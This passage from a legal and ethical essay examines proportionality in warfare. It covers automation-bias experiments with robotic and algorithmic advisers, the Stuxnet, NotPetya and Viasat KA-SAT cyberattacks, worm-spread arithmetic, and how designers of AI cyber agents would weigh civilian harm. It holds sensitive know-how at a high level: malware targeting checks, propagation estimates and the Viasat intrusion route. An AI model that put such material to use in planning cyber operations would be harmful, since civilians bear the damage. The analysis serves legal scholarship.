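Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images one after another, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its responses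 were random, half agreeing and half disagreeing. Nobody told participants this or whether their answers were right. The researchers tested 135 people in a laboratory and then 423 online.

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
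| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online version, when the robot contradicted people, their final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. They had seen a warning that mistakes could kill children, and most said they took the task seriously. The results differed only slightly between a robot that looked human and a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

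These results are striking, but participants sometimes had good reason to change their minds. They were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, and they could not know that the partner, who might have seen better, was guessing. They were also not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think a decision through before they see the machine's advice. That may need to involve more than choosing an answer first, since the participants had already done so and most still gave way.

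Soldiers may be better than civilians at deciding when to trust an algorithm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked adults in nine countries whether an aircraft was their own military's or an enemy's. Some then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and were told how well tested or trained that adviser was, before everyone had a chance to revise their answer. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

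That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers cannot prove that the AI education cadets receive at West Point made the difference. The cadets were also volunteers filling in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no superior pressing them for more targets. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who spoke to +972 Magazine said that his colleagues at first checked whether Lavender had made a mistake, but stopped once it proved right most of the time.

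Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

Neither experiment involved proportionality. Participants had to identify something, and there was a right answer. Someone who accepts a machine's judgement that eight deaths are not excessive would have even less to check it against. Much of what the officers in Gaza described is also better understood as following policy than as automation bias. They said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's identification of militants as an order. When an officer skips a check because his instructions do not require one, the remedy is to change the policy, and better training in how to doubt a machine would do little to help.

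### Similar systems in other armed forces

An IDF spokesman said that other militaries use databases like Lavender (UPI, 2024). Other militaries do use targeting software. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, according to Kahn and colleagues. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning to help identify targets. With Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

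This shows where the pressure to fix limits in advance comes from, but not that American officers used limits like those reported in Gaza. Officers could use the time that software saves in finding a target to weigh the strike or to find the next target. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how American forces hit thousands of Iranian targets in a short period, so much of the time saved probably went into more strikes. If 20 people now approve as many strikes as 2,000 once prepared, each has a hundred times as many to get through, and the quickest way to get through them is to apply a casualty limit fixed in advance.

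## Stuxnet and NotPetya, cyber weapons with and without built-in limits

The casualty limits that Israeli officers described were orders, which an officer can disobey. A programmer can instead write a limit into the weapon. Stuxnet, self-spreading malware that security researchers found in June 2010, infected computers all over the world but was built to damage only one kind of industrial plant. NotPetya also spread by itself but had no comparable limit. It started in Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled companies that had nothing to do with the war there.

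### What Stuxnet did

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Small industrial computers controlled the speed of the plant's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Stuxnet changed the speed until centrifuges broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. American newspapers reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were behind the operation.

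The control computers were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to reach them through other computers and removable drives. If a machine did not match the configuration its designers were looking for, Stuxnet copied itself to others but did not interfere with the equipment. It was also programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers, and Iran seems to have blocked that traffic in August.

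The damage at Natanz is less certain. Stuxnet is usually said to have disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. According to Iran Times, international inspectors found in late 2009 that the plant had stopped using that many, which makes the claim probable but does not prove it. Nobody is known to have died, and there are no reports of physical damage anywhere else.

### The case that Stuxnet was proportionate

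The proportionality rule applies only in armed conflict, and it is doubtful that Iran and its attackers were in one. Lawyers have still asked whether Stuxnet would have met the rule. *Cyber Attacks* (Jensen, 2013) reports that one of them, Jeremy Richmond, concluded that Stuxnet's designers clearly intended to comply with the law of war.

Stuxnet's designers could carry out the three tasks that Zając distinguishes before they released it. To estimate the civilian harm, they had to work out what Stuxnet would do to computers outside the plant, which was almost nothing. They could also assess the military advantage, because they knew which machines they wanted to break and the value of an enrichment plant does not change quickly. With so little civilian harm expected, there was little that could be judged excessive. The designers then wrote the result of these judgements into the code as a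 condition for doing damage, so Stuxnet, like a bomb, did not have to weigh anything when it reached its target at Natanz.

Stuxnet was more narrowly targeted than the Harpy, whose user does not know which radar it will hit. Stuxnet's target profile described one plant's equipment in such detail that another site was unlikely to match it.

Such a detailed profile takes a lot of work. Symantec thinks the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing, and that five to ten core developers may have spent six months on the project. The attackers released at least three versions between June 2009 and April 2010, so people had several chances to reconsider the judgement in the code.

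### Doubts about Stuxnet

The case for Stuxnet depends on the centrifuges having been a military objective. Iran has always described its enrichment programme as civilian. If that was true of Natanz, the plant was not a lawful target at all.

The more common objection is that Stuxnet spread. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) notes that it reached civilian industrial systems worldwide, so some people may question whether it complied with the principle of distinction. Jensen presumes that it spread further than the attackers intended. Symantec loosely calls the extra infections "collateral damage", but an infected computer that still works normally has suffered little or no harm in the legal sense.

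The extra infections still cost money, because somebody had to remove the code. If removal cost $100 per computer (an invented figure), the owners of the 40,000 or so infected computers outside Iran would have paid about $4 million in total. The check could also have failed. If it had failed on one infected computer in 10,000, Stuxnet might have interfered with about four machines outside Iran, and the harm would have depended heavily on whether one of them controlled a chemical plant. An attacker would have to include both the removal cost and the risk of failure in the estimate of civilian harm, but neither looks excessive compared with a serious setback to a nuclear weapons programme, if the attack achieved that.

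A harder objection is that Stuxnet's makers could not count on stopping it after its release. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen takes this to mean that a commander must keep watching a cyber tool and be ready to adjust the operation if it starts to have unlawful effects. Watching the network could give the operation away, but Jensen finds no exception in the law for that risk. Stuxnet's makers could receive reports from copies on connected computers, but they probably had no direct link to a copy inside the isolated plant.

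The end date only partly made up for this. Symantec found that the attackers had compiled the first of these versions on 22 June 2009, almost exactly three years before Stuxnet was set to stop spreading. In Zając's terms, that is a very late "expiry date" for a judgement made in advance. If Iran had agreed to give up enrichment in 2010, a copy that reached the plant in 2011 might still have broken centrifuges.

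Some critics feared that attacks like Stuxnet would make people afraid to rely on the internet. Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, describes a study in which he and the computer scientist Tyler Moore looked for such effects and found little evidence of them. People continued to go online in record numbers, and India, where Stuxnet had infected many computers, did not noticeably reduce its cooperation with the United States on cybersecurity. Rovner admits that the data were incomplete. The study also covered the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, so it cannot isolate the effect of Stuxnet.

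On the known facts, Stuxnet would probably have met the proportionality rule if the centrifuges were a lawful target. The lack of any reliable way to recall it is a better criticism than the number of computers it infected.

### What NotPetya did

The attackers behind NotPetya spread it through accounting software made by a small Ukrainian company. It encrypted hard drives so that computers could not run, and the attackers demanded payment to unlock them, but analysts soon suspected that money was not the motive. According to The Washington Times (2018), it spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until hackers leaked it. Rovner points out that NotPetya, unlike Stuxnet, had no check to protect machines other than its intended targets.

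The British and American governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied responsibility and noted that Russian computers had been infected too, as Fortune (2018) reports. The Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims.

The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Some of the largest victims reported these approximate losses:

| Company | Business | Loss |
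|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Construction | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Snacks | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

These figures are rough. An earlier tally by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gave $300 million for FedEx and about $150 million for Mondelez. The disruption is better documented. Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers, and TNT was still doing much of its work by hand in mid-July. Fortune (2017) reported that victims needed weeks to get factories and other critical systems running again because they had to replace damaged hard drives one by one.

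Sources disagree about where NotPetya did most of its damage. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but *Limiting viral spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) says most of it was elsewhere. If 80% of the $10 billion had been in Ukraine, the rest of the world would have lost $2 billion. The six companies in the table alone lost almost $2.3 billion, and probably little of that was in Ukraine. ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than financial losses.

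Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that malware spreading "recklessly, without bounds" violates every standard of proportionality. But Kaminska and colleagues note that no state formally accused Russia of breaking international law. They place NotPetya below the level of a use of force and conclude that the law of war did not govern it. That conclusion is questionable because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. Whether NotPetya was an "attack" in that conflict depends largely on whether loss of data and function counts as harm, which lawyers dispute.

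If NotPetya was an attack in the legal sense, it probably failed the test of distinction, which comes before proportionality. The attackers released it through ordinary businesses' accounting software, and nothing in the code is known to have singled out military computers. The difficulty of weighing the harm is easier to see with a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that has a legitimate military target but no limit on what it damages.

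### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose an army wants to disable the computers that the enemy uses to dispatch ammunition lorries. The army has a worm that wrecks every computer it reaches. Its staff expect 20 copies to escape into civilian networks, and they have to estimate how many civilian computers those copies will wreck.

The answer depends on R, the average number of further computers that each infected computer infects. The first computer infects R others, each of those infects R more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total, including the first computer, is:

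1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The table applies the formula to the 20 escaped copies:

| R | Computers wrecked per escaped copy | Computers wrecked by 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit from the formula | No limit from the formula |

If the commander thinks that stopping the lorries would justify wrecking at most 500 civilian computers, the attack is proportionate at an R of 0.9 and disproportionate at 0.99. If the staff estimated 0.9 and the true figure was 0.99, they would be off by only about 10%, but the worm would wreck ten times as many computers as they had told the commander.

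The same error matters far less with a bomb. If people are evenly spread, a blast radius 10% larger than estimated puts about 21% more of them at risk. That might change a close decision, but it would rarely make a clearly acceptable attack clearly excessive.

If R is above 1, the number of infected computers soon becomes very large. With an R of 2, one infected computer leads to 2,047 after ten rounds and more than two million after twenty. In practice, the worm stops when it runs out of vulnerable computers it can reach, or when people repair or disconnect them. The staff would therefore need to know how many vulnerable civilian computers there are and how quickly their owners would react.

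R can also hide a rare disaster, as the average did in the example of the radar beside the market. An R of 0.9 could mean that 99 infected computers in 100 infect nothing and the last one infects 90. That last computer might be in a branch office with an open connection to a multinational's whole network. TNT's infection spread this way, beginning in the company's Ukrainian operations and then moving throughout its network, according to a FedEx statement quoted in ITPro's *White House joins UK in blaming Russia for NotPetya cyberattack*.

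### How hard it is to know R

Stuxnet recorded details of each computer it infected, so researchers could partly reconstruct how it spread. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to 10 starting points in five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran. The attackers released the March 2010 version at only one of these starting points, yet that version accounted for 69% of the infections, or about 8,300. The other nine starting points averaged about 400 infections each.

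The code explains little of this difference. The April 2010 version was almost identical to the March version, and the attackers released it in the same organisation and two others, but it spread much less. The March copy may have started in a department with weaker security. The samples the company recovered may also have been unrepresentative.

If the formula applied exactly, R would have been about 0.9999 for the March release and about 0.998 for the others. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes R stays constant and the outbreak has run its course. But it shows that a difference of about 0.2% in R can produce twenty times as many infections. No test on a replica network could be expected to detect a difference that small, especially if it came from the habits of one office rather than from the code.

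### Distance and code as limits

The circle that analysts draw around a bomb's target is useful because blast and fragments weaken with distance. Malware doesn't weaken with distance as it spreads through a network, so a circle wouldn't show which computers are at risk. Maersk's headquarters is in Denmark, but its computers were in more danger from NotPetya than an unconnected computer next door to the Ukrainian software company.

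The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* compares the two kinds of attack in a table. The direct effects of a physical attack usually matter more than the indirect ones, while the reverse is usually true of a cyberattack. The table also lists cyberattacks as needing more intelligence to succeed. Staff planning a cyberattack therefore have to predict the indirect effects, which are the hardest to predict, and need more information to do it.

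A programmer can compensate by building limits into the code. The total harm is roughly the number of infected computers multiplied by the harm to each, and Stuxnet's designers tried to limit both. To limit its spread, for example, they made each copy on a removable drive delete itself after infecting three computers, but Stuxnet still escaped the organisations where it started. The limit on damage seems to have worked. Stuxnet did almost nothing to computers outside Natanz, so its designers did not need to know R very accurately. The supply service worm could work the same way. If it wrecked only computers that it had confirmed belonged to the supply service, it would do little direct harm to civilians whether it infected 200 of their computers or 2,000.

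Such a check only works if the target has distinctive features. Natanz had an unusual arrangement of industrial equipment, but a supply service may run the same office software on the same computers as a supermarket. The check also doesn't prevent reverberating effects. If a hospital orders its medicines through one of the supply service's servers, the worm could correctly identify that server, wreck it and leave the hospital without supplies.

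### What the attackers could have foreseen

Jensen gives the example of a commander who maps a network with the best technology available and monitors it continuously. If the malware then escapes through a link to a civilian network that the commander did not know about, the commander has not broken the law, because only expected harm counts.

NotPetya's makers would struggle to use this defence. They could not have known that Merck would lose $870 million, but they could have foreseen that the worm would spread beyond Ukraine. Foreign companies with Ukrainian branches also have to keep accounts there, and many connect those branches to their other offices. Russia cited infections on its own territory as evidence of its innocence. If Russia was responsible, those infections suggest that the attackers either underestimated how far NotPetya would spread or did not much care.

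Jensen argues that the difficulty of determining the extent of an attack's effects does not justify a commander in launching it. The arithmetic supports this view, because when R may be above 1, the commander cannot rely on an average and should compare the military advantage with the harm from infecting every vulnerable computer the worm could reach. Few military targets would justify infecting them all unless the harm to each computer was very small, as it was with Stuxnet.

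Attackers have made such predictions in the past. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners considered a cyberattack on Saddam Hussein's bank accounts but called it off because it would probably have affected European banks too.

The European banks and, on a larger scale, NotPetya raise the legal question of whether harm in countries outside the conflict counts. *Extraterritorial incidental civilian cyber harm*, a legal scenario from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, addresses this question. The Protocol's proportionality rule refers to civilians without mentioning nationality or place, which is a good reason to count them all. Otherwise an attacker could leave most of the losses in the table out of the comparison.

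Margulies (2020) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that a state should, where feasible, help repair the networks it has damaged, including those in third countries. He also argues that such repairs should reduce the civilian harm counted against the attack. Repair might work for damage that is slow or reversible, but it would have done less for a factory that NotPetya had already stopped. A state that denies responsibility for an attack also cannot openly offer to repair the damage.

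Kaminska and colleagues want states to review such operations at the design stage, because little can be done after release. The law usually separates a weapon's nature from its use, since the same rifle can be aimed at a soldier or a farmer. Kaminska and colleagues argue that this distinction makes no sense for self-spreading malware, because nobody aims it after release and its design determines what it will hit. They propose a non-binding norm under which states would design cyber operations so as not to cause indiscriminate damage, even outside armed conflict.

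Outsiders could partly check whether a state had followed this norm, because researchers can recover the code and see what limits it contained. That is better evidence than outsiders have about how Israeli officers applied their limits in Gaza, though software that chose its own steps would leave a less complete record in its code. But researchers cannot tell from the code why the designers included the limits. Stuxnet had to stay hidden for months to keep breaking centrifuges, and damage elsewhere would have led people to look for the cause, so its designers had a military reason to be careful as well as a legal one. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a whole economy would not have that military reason.

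## The Viasat attack and the question of which civilian harms count

About an hour before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They had a plausible military target, and they sent commands to the modems rather than releasing self-spreading malware like NotPetya. No deaths have been reported. Yet the operation is hard to assess under the proportionality rule because governments and lawyers disagree about whether most of the harm counts.

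### What happened to the modems

The modems connected customers to KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems. Shortly after 3:00 UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attackers also sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Between about 4:15 and 5:00, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network.

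The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine. Several thousand customers lost service there, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). Enercon said only that the turbines were in central Europe, though many accounts call them German. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) confirms disruption to turbine maintenance in Germany but gives no number. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, and grid operators could still control them, according to company statements in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind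 turbines back online*. Reconnecting them took weeks. On 22 March, 618 wind farms were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines.

The United States, Britain, the European Union and others blamed Russia in May 2022. Russia routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

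Accounts differ on how badly the attack damaged the modems. Viasat reported that it found no damage to physical components and that a factory reset would fully restore a modem. It sent out new modems where that was the quickest way to reconnect customers. But Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out", according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* quotes Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired". Joyce's remark is compatible with Viasat's report if customers could not do the reset at home, but the British quotation is harder to reconcile with that report.

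### Where each step stalls

KA-SAT was a dual-use object. Gulf Today reports that it connected Ukrainian military and police units, according to government contracts that Reuters reviewed. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly, so any military modems that failed were probably on the consumer part of the network.

Military use can make a network a lawful target, but a modem in a French farmhouse contributes nothing to Ukraine's defence. If each modem is a separate object, the attackers disabled tens of thousands of civilian objects and should have confined their commands to Ukraine if they could. If the whole network is one military objective, damage to the farmhouse modem may not count as civilian harm, which would leave only the household's loss of service to weigh.

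The military advantage is also uncertain. In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora described "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He later said that journalists had misunderstood him, and explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the armed forces could still coordinate because they relied mainly on land lines and used satellites as a backup. Critics replied that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. It is "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the attack made front-line communications worse, according to a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

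The legal test depends on the advantage that the attackers anticipated. Cutting a backup is valuable only if the main line is likely to fail. Russian planners knew what their missiles and jammers would hit that morning, so they could judge that likelihood better than outsiders can now.

The attackers had access to the system that managed the modems, so they may have had a better estimate of how many civilians would be affected than many bomber crews do. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment* gives Denmark's assessment that Russia knew about the effects beyond Ukraine. A comment in MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) notes that the disabled turbines gave the EU a pretext to react, which suggests that Russia had a reason to avoid disabling them. Both could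 be right, since an attacker can expect harm without wanting it.

Even an exact count of the disabled modems would not be an estimate of civilian harm in the treaty's terms. If two weeks without internet is neither an injury nor damage to a civilian object, there may be nothing to weigh against the military advantage, however small.

### When disabling something is an attack

The proportionality rule covers only attacks, which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The drafters in 1977 were thinking of violence that breaks things or hurts people, and most cyber operations do neither.

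The best-known attempt to apply the definition to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding work by a group of international experts. Under Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether objects that stop working without breaking count as damaged. Most accepted loss of function as damage if restoring it requires new physical parts, as Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025).

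Rain Liivoja, a law professor, arranges the main views from narrowest to broadest in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026). CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* names some of the states that hold them. Each view gives a different answer for KA-SAT:

| What the operation must do to count as an attack | Who supports this view | Was disabling the modems an attack? |
|---|---|---|
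| Kill, injure or cause physical damage | Israel, Denmark, Peru | Probably not |
| As above, but damage includes a loss of function that only new parts can restore | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine | Only if the modems needed new parts |
| Disable the target | The ICRC, France, Germany, Japan | Yes |
| Corrupt or destroy data | Several states that treat data as an object | Yes |

If a reset was enough to restore the modems, the operation against Ukraine's communications was probably not an attack by Ukraine's own standard. Viasat and the British government describe that technical detail differently. The answer would also depend on what the attackers expected their commands to do, since the experts' test is based on the expected result.

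The US Defense Department's law of war manual uses another test. According to Bobenrieth, it treats a cyber operation as an attack if causing the same effects by physical means would count as a use of force. Physically smashing 30,000 modems would presumably qualify. But it is unclear whether a cyber operation has the same effects if a reset can restore the modems.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions. They class six as restrictive because these states require physical harm or effects like those of conventional weapons. They class twelve as expansive because these do not require physical damage. The other six do not elaborate or want more study. Colombia and Slovenia joined the expansive group in 2025. States that are silent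 may lean toward the restrictive view.

Sources disagree on how to classify New Zealand's position, which covers "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and class the position as restrictive, while CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage.

Israel defends the narrow view partly by pointing out, in its position published on the Cyber Policy Portal, that armies have never treated economic sanctions or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. Israel does count a loss of function that leads to physical damage. For example, cutting the power to a military airfield is an attack if an aircraft can be expected to crash as a result.

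Even when an operation is not an attack, the duty of "constant care" applies, and the army may not direct the operation at civilians. But that duty does not explicitly require the army to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage. Under the narrow view, an army could cut off a million households to disable one military terminal without breaking the proportionality rule, as long as it expected no physical harm.

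People depend on networks for much that they once got from physical things, which is a strong reason to prefer the broader view. The advantage of the narrow view is its clear boundary. If every disabled device counts, a commander might need a full proportionality assessment before freezing one enemy laptop for ten minutes.

### Data and lost service

The attack on KA-SAT worked by overwriting data, so it also raises the question of whether data is an "object" that an attacker can damage. Those who think it isn't argue that objects are visible and tangible. In their survey, Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states that had published a view. Two of these, Israel and Denmark, say that data is not an object, although an operation against it may still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. Seven, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, say that data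 is an object, and two leave the question open.

The ICRC argues more narrowly that failing to protect essential civilian data, such as medical records, tax records and bank accounts, would defeat the purpose of the law. This is persuasive, since losing a hospital's records can hurt patients more than losing some of its furniture. But it does not help much with KA-SAT, because the customers' loss was the service, and the modem settings mattered to them only because the service depended on them.

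Whether an operation is an attack and which harms the attacker must count are separate questions. Biggio and Kastelic show this with an imaginary operation against the power supply of two data centres, one military and one holding social security records. If staff expect the operation to start fires, it is an attack whether or not a state treats data as an object. A state that does not would count only the damage to buildings and equipment, while one that does would add the lost records and might find the same attack excessive.

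Loss of service raises a similar problem. Rule 113 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* restates the proportionality rule for cyber attacks, and its commentary excludes inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear from the harm that an attacker must weigh. The American manual has similarly given a minor, brief interruption of civilians' internet service as an example of harm that generally need not count.

That seems right for an evening without films. It is harder to accept for a farmer whose only telephone uses the satellite link and who cannot call an ambulance for two weeks. The KA-SAT interruption was not brief for everyone, and Enercon's service teams spent weeks replacing hardware in turbines. Neither source gives a number of hours or households at which inconvenience becomes harm.

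States agree more when an outage kills someone. According to CCDCOE, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States all count foreseeable reverberating effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. Denmark does so even though it takes the narrow view of "attack". The dispute about lost service therefore matters most in cases like KA-SAT, where many civilians lose a useful service but nobody is expected to die.

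### The case for reversible operations

The same features make such operations attractive. Suppose an army wants to cut off the enemy's supply service on the first day of an offensive. It can bomb a telephone exchange and kill eight civilians, or disable 30,000 modems for two weeks without killing anyone. (These numbers are invented.) Most people would rather lose their internet connection for two weeks than have eight neighbours killed, so if both attacks would work equally well, the commander can choose to disable the modems without deciding how many civilian lives cutting off the service is worth.

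The duty to take precautions supports this choice. It also requires an attacker to choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that an attacker may even have to use an operation that affects only data, if that would endanger civilians least.

Supporters of the narrow view can also argue that strict rules might discourage the gentler method. If disabling the modems needs as much legal review as a bombing, a hurried commander may choose the bomb because the staff already have a procedure for it. But the broad view only requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage, and an outage that endangers nobody should usually pass that test unless the advantage is trivial.

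The advantage from a reversible operation is often temporary too. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, argues that it is very hard to disable a target for long by cyber means alone, so he expects armies to use cyber operations mainly alongside conventional weapons. In 2007, for example, Israel reportedly used techniques similar to electronic jamming to neutralise Syrian air defences temporarily so that its aircraft could bomb a nuclear reactor. This may have spared the radar crews, but it helped make a bombing possible. Similarly, if the two-week outage only delays the strike on the telephone exchange, the eight civilians may still die.

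"Reversible" also describes damage to equipment better than harm to the people who rely on it. A technician can restore a modem but cannot undo a death that happened while it was off. The attacker usually does not control how quickly repairs happen. Enercon needed nearly eight weeks to reconnect most of its turbines, partly because many wind farms had no backup link, so an attacker who assumed a two-day outage would have greatly underestimated how long the disruption would last.

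Finally, comparing disabling the modems with bombing the exchange is fair only if the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb. A method that seems harmless is easier to approve, so a commander who would never bomb the exchange for a small advantage might readily disable the modems, and might do so every week.

### What an agent's designer would have to decide

A human commander can order an operation like the one against KA-SAT without answering most of these questions. The designer of an AI cyber agent would find it harder to leave them unanswered, because the agent needs some way to rank the routes it finds. Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, expects legal review to move from individual operations to the design, training and testing of such systems. He writes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that this may force states to clarify the rules,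 at least internally.

The designer must first decide when the agent should assess proportionality. If it does so only when it predicts physical damage, it has no reason under that rule to choose a route that cuts off 300 households over one that cuts off 30,000. If it does so whenever it changes data, it will have to assess almost every step, because even deleting a temporary file changes data.

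The designer must then decide what to count and how much weight to give it. Suppose the agent has two ways to disable the database that dispatches ammunition lorries. One disables 30,000 civilian modems for 14 days, which makes 420,000 household-days without internet. The other cuts the power to a relay station and a nearby clinic, with a 50% chance that one patient dies. Write w for the weight of one household-day, measured in deaths. The modem route does less harm if:

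420,000 × w < 0.5

That holds if w is below about one 840,000th of a death. At one millionth, the modem route counts as 0.42 deaths and the agent chooses it. At one hundred-thousandth, it counts as 4.2 deaths and the agent cuts the clinic's power instead. All these figures are invented, and neither weight comes from the law. If two weeks offline is mere inconvenience, a weight of zero would follow the Tallinn commentary, but the agent would then ignore any number of disconnected households.

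Training the agent on military lawyers' decisions would only make the weight harder to find or dispute. The designer could instead forbid any route that affects civilian systems. That would protect civilians well but rule out most operations on a shared network such as KA-SAT.

The estimate also depends on how long repairs take and which consequences the agent counts. If customers need four weeks to get new modems, the number of household-days doubles. If the agent counts only the disabled modems, it misses harms such as a farmer being unable to call an ambulance. A designer who wanted the agent to include those harms would need to know who uses each connection and for what. Viasat itself often lacked this information because it sold through distributors.

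Allies may not be able to share one set of answers. Biggio and Kastelic class Britain's position on "attack" as restrictive and Germany's as expansive. If the two countries used the same agent in a joint operation, a step might need a proportionality assessment under Germany's position but not count as an attack under Britain's. Bobenrieth reports that the experts on her panel agreed that states sharing AI tools must each meet their own legal obligations. The agent would therefore have to apply the stricter answer or identify which state's operation it was carrying out.

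## AI cyber agents that choose their own steps

A designer could decide which harms an AI cyber agent must count and how much weight to give each, and still not know which systems the agent will enter. The makers of self-spreading malware cannot be sure how many computers it will reach, but they program in advance what it does to each one. Stuxnet's makers, for example, knew that an ordinary office computer would keep working after infection. An AI agent receives a goal, such as disabling the database that dispatches ammunition lorries, and chooses its own steps as it runs, so the person who launches it may not know which systems it will enter or what it will do there.

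Agents are not necessarily more harmful on average. An agent does not need to copy itself, so it might reach the database through five machines, whereas Stuxnet infected about 100,000. It can also stop once the database is down. But the proportionality rule depends on the harm that may be expected from a particular attack, and that harm is hard to estimate if nobody knows what route the agent will take.

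### How an unknown route affects the comparison

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the enemy's networks contain 500 systems, each of which gives access to 10 others, and that the agent will make five moves. It could take 10⁵, or 100,000, different paths. Staff who spent a minute estimating the civilian harm from each path would need about 69 days of nonstop work.

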